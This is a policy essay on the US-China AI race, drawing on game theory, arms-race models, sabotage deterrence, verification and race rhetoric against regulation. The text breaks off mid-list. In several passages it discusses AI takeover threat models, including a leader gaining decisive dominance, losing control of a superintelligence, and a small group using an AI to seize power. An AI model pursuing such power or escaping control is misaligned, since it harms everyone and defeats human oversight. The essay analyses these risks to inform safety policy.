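Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, gives a mixed answer in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026). In cybersecurity and military espionage, he says, the best system matters and the second best may not work. A country's advantage in those fields depends on how its AI compares with its rival's, so one side's gain is the other's loss. For most of the economy, he expects the effects to depend on how people use AI in their jobs, which has little to do with which country reached the frontier first.

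He compares frontier AI to a car whose top speed keeps rising. The difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver but hardly to anyone else. Likewise, the group of people who need the very best model may keep shrinking.

Many benefits of AI are also easy to share. If a Chinese laboratory uses AI to find a cure for a disease, Americans can use it too. Competition for market share is closer to zero-sum, but losing customers to a foreign competitor is not a military defeat.

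Some harms would fall on everyone. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is less like an arms race than like a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may reach the riches first or break the ice under everyone.

### Whether there is a finish line

The case for a finish line comes from what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the dominance doctrine. They describe it without endorsing it:

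1. AI becomes able to do most or all of the work of improving AI.
2. Progress then speeds up so much that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including ones that neutralise nuclear missiles.
4. It can then disarm its rivals at little cost, stop their AI programmes and stay on top for good.

The second step is mostly arithmetic. Suppose China stays exactly six months behind. If AI's abilities double every four months, the leader's AI is about 2.8 times as capable as China's. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. The same six-month lead is therefore far more valuable when progress is faster.

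Furman thinks the race has no finish line and countries will be "constantly racing". He also thinks it foolish to expect a country to completely contain what it learns about AI, because China will copy some American discoveries and the United States will copy some Chinese ones. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian think tank oiip, calls this a rubber-band dynamic, because models that anyone can download have consistently closed most of the gap with the most advanced models within months. The Cipher Brief adds that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a lasting advantage.

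This is good evidence about AI so far, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI improves itself. In that world, a leader might stop releasing its models, and a follower who needs six months to copy a system would be copying one long out of date. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the strongest critics of race framing, concedes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that such a change is plausible at some point. But the doctrine also depends on the weapons in the third step, which people have to test and manufacture in large numbers. A lead of months in designing them might shrink a good deal during testing and manufacture.

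Trump's officials do not agree on what winning the AI race would mean. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. If Sacks is right, winning mostly means gaining market share, which a country can later lose.

### China's aims

China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from then. China's plans since have mostly been about putting AI to use. Transformer reports that AI+, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths".

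China's conduct is better evidence than its documents, because a government can leave things out of them. Any serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would need to gather a huge number of chips, and Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to do this. Private Chinese spending on AI was also only $7.8 billion in 2023, about a ninth of the American figure. Zhipu AI, one of the country's leading developers, has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

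The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that their companies want AGI. However, several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body to learn about the physical world. If they are right, the American approach of adding ever more computing power to language models is the wrong way to build it.

A hawk can answer that China spends less on frontier AI because it cannot buy the chips. If so, its emphasis on practical uses would be weak evidence of what it wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, partly supports this when she says that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, which include its industry, data and many mid-level engineers. A country with different strengths might choose differently, and so might China if it had more chips.

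NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. That would explain why China might publicly favour cooperation while racing in private. But this theory is hard to test, because both aggressive and peaceful statements would count as evidence of racing. China's chips and data centres are better evidence, and so far they suggest that it is trying to keep up and profit from AI more than it is committing everything to reaching superintelligence first.

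China remains a significant rival even though it emphasises practical uses of AI. According to The Cipher Brief, China is probably ahead in spreading AI through its economy, and a country that uses AI better may end up richer and stronger than the one that invented it. The competition between nations is real, but it looks more like the spread of electricity than the race to build the atomic bomb.

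### Who promotes the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence so it can permanently dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, traces how American technology companies have used this story. One co-author's account in Transformer gives the example of Sam Altman, who told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

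Companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must beat China and should therefore sell it fewer chips, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Companies have also cited the race to argue against safety rules. Each policy helps the company that recommends it, which is a good reason to check that company's claims about China.

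The fact that companies make money from the idea of an AI race does not show that the idea is false. Krupp, which made armour for the German fleet, helped to fund a campaign for a bigger navy, and the battleship race was still real. Furman calls the claim that America cannot slow down because of China "one part sincerity" and one part convenient excuse. The strongest part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore the evidence about China's behaviour, which matters whether or not companies profit from the idea of a race.

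### The nuclear analogy

American officials and commentators often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and the comparison is partly apt. Both technologies came out of science that many countries understood, both could change the balance of power, and both depend on scarce materials. Advanced chips are to AI roughly what enriched uranium is to a bomb, and few factories can make them.

The comparison with an arms race fails first because AI is harder to measure than weapons. Inspectors can count warheads and the missiles that carry them. Even so, in 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show how good the model inside is. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are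 imprecise and often wrong.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what one would need to know to measure America's lead over China, including how many chips China can make, how good they are, how many it smuggles in and how much money its companies have. Without reliable answers, estimates differ widely. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Earlier that year, The Cipher Brief put it at two or three months. Which estimate people have read may affect whether they think the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

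AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments built the bomb in secret and kept it, while companies build frontier AI and sell access to it by subscription. Some companies let anyone download their models for free, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

The nuclear analogy may also understate the danger of falling behind in AI. For decades China had at most a few hundred warheads and the United States had thousands, yet China could still deter an attack because a few surviving missiles would have been enough to retaliate. If Furman is right that second-best AI may not work in cybersecurity, a country that is behind in AI may have no equivalent of a small but sufficient arsenal.

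### One-sided and mistaken races

A race can be real even if only one side declares it. In Richardson's equations, *l* measures how strongly China acts in response to American advances, and China could respond to every advance without calling it a race. If China did not respond at all, *l* would be zero and so would *kl*, and the build-up could not grow without limit, however many American politicians declared a race. The United States would arm more than it otherwise would have and then level off.

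A false belief can also start a race. Suppose k and l are 0.1 and a and b are 0.2, as in the earlier example, and g and h are 10. Both countries then settle at 100. Now suppose the United States wrongly believes that China always has 60 more than it does. The United States builds up to 140, and China, reacting to the actual American buildup, goes up to 120. China has added 20, a third of the excess the United States imagined, and intelligence reports that Chinese spending is rising will now be accurate. If both reacted strongly enough for kl to exceed ab, even a small mistake could start a runaway race between two countries that would otherwise have had no reason to arm.

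There are signs of how this might happen with AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by announcing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time. A Chinese participant there said that the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The atomic bomb began with a mistaken race. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because refugee scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war, but the Americans did not find this out until late 1944. By then the project was close to success, and it continued. Given what the Americans knew in 1942, they were probably right to be afraid. The Soviet Union, which had run only a small bomb programme during the war, made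 it a top priority after Hiroshima and tested its first bomb in 1949.

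## Whether it makes sense for a country to race

Even if China is not racing today, an American president could decide that the United States should race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as an AI policy driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else. A country that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow other countries' developers.

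### The case for racing

Although they oppose racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for it carefully. It rests on four assumptions:

1. People can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. Every other country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
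4. Some rival is already racing or probably will.

If all four are true, a country that holds back depends on a rival to respect its independence. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. The U.S.-China Commission's proposed Manhattan Project would have made racing official U.S. policy.

Delay also has drawbacks. AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so more people could die if it arrives later. Safety researchers may need the most capable models, both to study and to help with their research. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety work too.

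The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Her chapter "Racing Toward Clarity" is in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume produced with RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government. She says the period before AGI is ambiguous because each side has to guess how close the other is, and a shorter period leaves less time for a disastrous wrong guess. The volume's contributors disagree about whether this ambiguity or the race itself is the greater danger. Kreps's argument is weakest if the second assumption is true and AGI brings dominance, because the ambiguity would then end with one nuclear power learning that it has lost, which may be the most dangerous moment.

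### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams choose when several compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

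A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It has two options:

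- Overtake the leader, which is worth about s − D.
- Let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e).

Overtaking is better when s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which is the same as *s* being greater than D/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = D / e

or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, it can afford 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe.

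This result implies that a longer lead allows more safety, as advocates of racing say, but so does a less hostile relationship. A policy that lengthens the lead but makes the rival more hostile can therefore reduce safety. For example, if tighter export controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the achievable level of safety would fall from 60% to 50%.

More competitors raise the chance of disaster, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. An American race against China is also a race among several American companies, so it may be closer to the five-team case.

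According to the paper's abstract, danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support only part of this claim. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, they give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

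Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, but that at the lower level of enmity, two teams that already know their own capabilities become safer by learning each other's. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, while a team that knows both capabilities cuts corners when the race is close. Sharing information can be harmful when capability counts for more and risk-taking for less. With capabilities between 0 and 2 and maximum enmity, it raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%.

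Complete ignorance of who is ahead isn't realistic, because AI companies advertise their test results. The finding still complicates Kreps's hope for clarity. Knowing who is ahead could make generals less likely to miscalculate, but it could also show the runner-up that cutting corners might be enough to win.

### A game between two countries

In that model, everyone is already racing. A simpler game can show whether a country should race at all. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

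Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. For each country, getting powerful AI first is worth 1, its rival getting it first is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. If both hold back, they are equally likely to be first and the chance of disaster is 2%, so each has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735. If only one races, it is first unless there is a disaster, which has probability *d1*. If both race, they are again equally likely to be first, but the probability of disaster is *d2*.

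| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.735 | 0.5 × (1 − d1) |
| **Race** | 1 − d1 | 0.75 × (1 − d2) |

The best choice depends on how dangerous racing is.

| Chance of disaster if one races, if both do | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30%, 40% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Do what the rival does |
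| 30%, 60% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.60, though both would get 0.735 if they held back. The middle row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may leave to chase a hare if they doubt one another. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The bottom row has no dilemma, because racing against a rival that is also racing is so dangerous that coming second is better.

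With these numbers, racing against a rival that holds back makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 26.5%. That limit depends heavily on how bad it would be for the rival to win. If a Chinese victory were worth nothing to Americans, racing alone would make sense at any risk up to 51%, and joining a race China had started would always make sense. If a Chinese victory were worth 0.9, the limit would be about 7%. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

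*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will accept a 10% risk to humanity to avoid a 20% risk to their country. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

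Whether racing makes sense also depends on the value of winning. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which China and the United States were approaching AGI. Participants considered measures that would speed up American AI but could make a crisis more dangerous. How seriously they considered them depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be.

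### Which game it is

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, summarises their position as wanting to stop but being unable to. In a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, incentives also favour speed until rivals have a way to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side understands the dangers, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows this. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

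*The Manhattan Trap* holds that racing to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because racing is very dangerous even for a country that does it alone. For AI to bring dominance over every other army and every other AI, it would probably have to improve extremely quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Assuming that AI would bring such dominance therefore makes winning very valuable, but also raises *d1*, the danger of racing alone.

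It also raises the risk of war, since a rival facing permanent defeat might attack first. According to the paper, a country could race without much risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and the main reason to race disappears.
- It can keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres.
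- Its rivals think they can still win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

This argument is strong against people who expect AI to bring sudden dominance. It is much weaker against those who want their country to stay six months ahead because better AI helps its economy and army, a goal the paper does not count as a race to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because being first might not bring dominance. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5, mostly because of the benefits of cooperation. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

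The dangers of mutual racing take up the longest part of the paper, but they leave the game a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The paper's conclusion depends on doubts about dominance and hopes for cooperation, which are harder to establish. It could have relied more on the dangers, since a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, and this would lower the payoff of 4 for racing alone as well.

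They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever anyone else does, because they consider that unrealistic. Yet that scenario is the one that most worries advocates of racing. In the illustrative game, whether to join such a race depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If China's racing alone carries a 30% chance of disaster, the United States should join as long as its joining raises the chance to no more than 53%. An advocate of racing can argue that most of the danger exists once China races, so America might as well compete. The best reply is that a close race is much more dangerous than a one-sided one, because a leader with no close rival can be careful without losing its lead.

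Rendall and colleagues identify three risks of racing: being overtaken, causing a war and losing control of AI. A country that starts a race may not win it, whereas in the game a lone racer always wins. If the United States provokes China into racing and then loses, it will have created the threat it feared.

They are less sure about war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over a computer project that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an AI race could make fighting more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. Racing might also speed up the automation of weapons, leaving less time to think in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even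 a superintelligence could overcome the measures countries would take to protect their nuclear weapons. If he is right, countries have less reason to attack a rival's AI project or to race.

Loss of control is different because it would harm the winner too. If it could cause human extinction, it is worse than a rival's dominance, and the game may match the bottom row of the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their payoffs.

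### What the winner would get

Even without a disaster, winning may be worth less than advocates of racing expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country with generation 30 AI might defeat one that still has generation 15, but that no country could defeat a rival just one generation behind. If so, a country would need a very long lead, and being first to AGI would not be enough.

A long lead is also hard to keep, because rivals can steal models. On a widely used five-level security scale, a company at level five could withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states. In 2025, outside experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States gains little from racing if China can steal its AI, and that China has more reason to attack if it can't.

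The winner might also be a very small group. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat the Chinese army could probably defeat the American one as well, and would have little to fear from Congress or the courts. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could use it to take power. People who want America to win so that democracy survives need a plan for this, and developing the system quickly and in secret makes such a plan harder to carry out. A Chinese victory could still be worse, because Americans would at least start with working courts and elections, which Chinese citizens do not have.

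Controlling AI solves only some of the problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish five kinds of catastrophe that AI could cause, and only one requires an AI that pursues the wrong goals. During the race and after it, an obedient AI could still help a tyrant, lead a frightened rival to start a war, or gradually take over so many roles that people lose their influence.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

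In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different way to prevent a race. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction". No country would try to build a superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals would start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

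The threat of sabotage can deter a country from racing even if the sabotage might fail. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 0.90. If successful sabotage lets the saboteur build powerful AI first, at the usual 2% risk of disaster, the sabotaged country gets 0.49. Racing alone then stops making sense once the chance of successful sabotage is above about 40%. This calculation assumes that sabotage never leads to war, and critics mainly dispute that assumption.

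Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even during wars, states have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks. AI may also get better at finding and fixing weaknesses in its own developers' systems. If sabotage stops working, only missiles are left, and a country might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believes that a superintelligence is inside. The threat of attack also deters leaders only if they already believe that AI is dangerous enough for their rivals to attack over it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't expect an attack, and so won't be deterred.

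Sabotage cannot stop progress forever either, because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their critique "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot tell which risk is greater. They think sabotage deserves more attention if there is good evidence that a rival is about to gain dominance or that a catastrophe is close.

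RAND researchers have suggested less aggressive ways to avoid disaster. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

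In the illustrative game, this kind of preparation raises the value of coming second. If a rival's victory were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, the United States would have reason to race alone only when the chance of disaster was below 7%. The United States can also prepare without an agreement with China. But preparation works only if a country can defend itself against a rival with better AI, and anyone who expects AI to bring dominance will reject that assumption.

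### Spending a lead on safety

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would "cash in" part of a lead on safety work and use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. The formula s = D/e supports the first part of the plan, because a longer lead lets the leader be safer. But the leader would have to know how long its lead is, keep it, and be willing to use it for safety work.

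If the leader underestimates its lead, it will sacrifice safety unnecessarily. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 60%. If it believes it is only 0.1 ahead, it will choose 20%. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 have ranged from two to seven months, so a mistake this large is quite possible.

Tests that show a model is dangerous are useful only if somebody can then stop development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this point from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who says developers need to stop or slow down when their AI is about to become more capable than they can safely handle. Racing makes this harder because the reasons for speed remain after a bad test result. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having kept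 the promise. A government in a race would face similar pressure, though OpenAI's case does not show that a government would break its own promises.

Racing also reduces the time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. This weakens the argument that racing helps safety research by providing better models sooner, because researchers would have less time with each one.

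Suppose AI would become dangerous in four years without a race and in two years with one, and that racing would give the United States a six-month lead to use for safety work at the end. Not racing would give researchers 24 more months, spread over every generation of models, while racing would give them six extra months with the best models. Racing would be better for safety only if a month with the best models were worth more than four ordinary months. That could be true if AI does most of the research by then, but many of the necessary precautions, such as passing laws or negotiating with China, would still take people months or years.

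Finally, the lead may be smaller when it is needed. China could steal the American model during the pause or use the time to catch up, and the more valuable the model, the harder Chinese spies would try to get it.

Governments can also improve safety without leading the race by sharing what they learn. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend doing the same with methods for controlling AI, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI.

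Better safety methods could also lead countries to race. If they lowered the chance of disaster from 30 and 40% to 10 and 20%, the illustrative stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had been holding back, with 0.735 each, might start racing and end up with 0.60 each. That is more than they would get by racing without the new methods, but less than they had before. Safety research therefore cannot replace an agreement, but this is not a good reason to hide it, because the countries may race anyway.

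### Verifying a slowdown

What an agreement needs depends on which game the countries are playing. In a stag hunt, each side holds back if it is confident the other will, so inspections may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country wants to race even when it knows its rival is holding back, so the agreement needs both inspections to detect cheating and a penalty large enough to deter it.

*The Manhattan Trap* says a ban on superintelligence could work even if verification were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

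The payoffs in the illustrative stag hunt are much less favourable to restraint. Mutual restraint is worth 0.735, only slightly more than the 0.70 from racing alone, so a country should hold back only if it is at least 74% sure that its rival will too. If the chance of disaster were 50% when one country raced and 60% when both did, being 18% sure would be enough. Weak verification can therefore be enough if leaders are convinced that racing is very dangerous even for a country that does it alone, but inspections have to be good if leaders think the danger comes mostly from the competition.

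Arms control often fails because inspections reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a country has to show enough to prove it is keeping its promises, but not so much that the other side learns how to defeat it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this balance is hardest to strike when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widespread in both the army and the economy. AI as a whole meets both conditions, since the same model can help an accountant and a military commander.

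*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a project to build superintelligence would be relatively easy to monitor. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would depend on its product until it succeeded. Countries could keep military AI in separate buildings so that inspectors would not see it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could catch some of what satellites missed.

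However, the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots, and the computers that train a new model can serve customers afterwards. An inspector who finds a huge data centre would need to know what its computers were doing to tell whether it breached the agreement or was an ordinary business, and that is the kind of information companies and governments most want to keep secret. This makes verification harder than the paper suggests, though perhaps not impossible, because an agreement could limit the size of the largest training runs without restricting anything else.

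According to the paper, the fear of war should be enough to deter countries from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want enforcement and mention severe economic sanctions, but they admit that there are few concrete proposals. Sanctions may not deter a country that expects to dominate the world within a year.

Better AI training methods would gradually make cheating easier. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, after five years a secret project would need only about 3% as many chips as it does now. Countries might also learn to spread training over many small sites, which satellites would be less likely to notice.

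## How governments use the race argument and what they have agreed

American politicians mostly use the idea of a race with China to argue against regulating AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind such statements the "Regulation Sacrifice". Under this reasoning, a country gives up safety rules to get ahead and plans to write new ones once its lead is secure. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether giving up the rules would make a country safer even if the race is real.

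### Fewer rules at home, weaker agreements abroad

Soon after returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI and called its requirements a threat to American leadership. AI companies wrote to the government with similar arguments. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead, and suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Democrats tend to say that well-designed rules would help America lead, so they also accept leading as the aim.

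Abiri thinks framing AI as a race turns questions with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival, so that lenient regulation looks like the only patriotic choice. For example, a senator who wants companies to test a model for three months before releasing it has to explain why she would let China gain three months.

Abiri finds a narrower version of the same thing in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules for chatbots that included a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that answers be accurate. They dropped both from the final version but kept the security assessments and the political censorship. Abiri admits the evidence about their motives is circumstantial, because the Chinese government makes policy in private.

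Each government fears international limits that would bind it more than its rival. The United States says authoritarian states would ignore a cap on frontier AI, and China opposes any framework that might contain its progress. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but Abiri finds no firm commitment in it except to meet again. The G7 countries' system for reporting the risks of advanced models is also voluntary. Rivalry is probably not the only reason for the lack of binding limits, since most Bletchley signatories have no hope of leading in AI and still did not agree to any among themselves.

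### Whether giving up rules makes a country safer

According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A lead gained by skipping rules lasts.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Being ahead adds more security than the missing rules take away.

His best evidence is how quickly a lead can shrink. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The top American model's advantage there over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and far more private investment. Training keeps getting cheaper, many companies publish their models, and researchers take what they know to their next job, all of which help rivals catch up. Votes by chatbot users are a poor guide to who has the best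 AI for cyberattacks, but most estimates of America's lead in 2026 run from two to seven months, which also suggests that it is short.

Abiri discusses the security dangers in the order Amodei presented them to the Senate in 2023. The nearest is deception, such as the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly sent share prices down in May 2023. Labels recording where an image came from would help catch such fakes, but companies have been slow to add them without a legal duty. Within a few years, AI may help amateurs make biological weapons, and governments would want companies to test their models for this and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Later, a country that has dismantled its oversight might build an AGI it cannot control.

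Abiri's argument that leads are short weakens his argument about security. If AI spreads within months, a Chinese model that anyone can download may soon provide as much information about viruses as an American model that regulators have tested. Rules for American developers would then delay the danger by only a few months unless other countries adopted them too. Rules that apply at a later stage, such as requiring laboratories to check their orders for dangerous DNA, are more useful because they can stop a terrorist no matter whose AI he used.

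### How much rules slow a country down

Abiri is least convincing when he argues that good regulation need not slow anyone down. He cites a British programme that let financial firms test new products under supervision and cut the time to approval by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process. He also points out that the typical American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, but this was partly because companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. These cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. Even a 9.9-month review would take longer than most estimates of America's lead in AI.

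Abiri concedes that some rules are costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In China, a security assessment delayed Ernie, the chatbot made by the search company Baidu, by about six months. Abiri rightly cites this as evidence that China regulates AI too, but it also shows that such an assessment can take as long as the entire American lead. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks.

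The effect of a regulation on a country's lead in AI depends on whether the delay it causes happens once or keeps growing. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a new law requires a month of testing before each release. The lead shrinks to five months and stays there, because developers can work on the next model during the test. If the law instead slows development by 10%, the United States loses 1.2 months every year, and its lead is gone in five years. Both examples assume that China's speed does not change. Zuckerberg's warning about a single month's delay concerns the first kind of rule, but the case against regulation is much stronger for the second.

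In July 2025 the American government published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily. The plan says AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at this early stage. It tells federal agencies to find regulations that hold AI back and revise or repeal them, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal money on AI.

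Yet the plan also includes some of the safeguards that Abiri wants. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer, and the plan calls for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' word. It also recommends testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to control AI. This suggests that a government can keep the rules that address a specific danger and drop the ones that mostly add paperwork, which seems a better reply to Abiri than claiming that all rules make a country lose the race. The remaining disagreement is about which rules belong in which group, and whether a government that has promised to remove red tape will judge that fairly.

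### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, and he still opposes a halt. He now proposes three steps:

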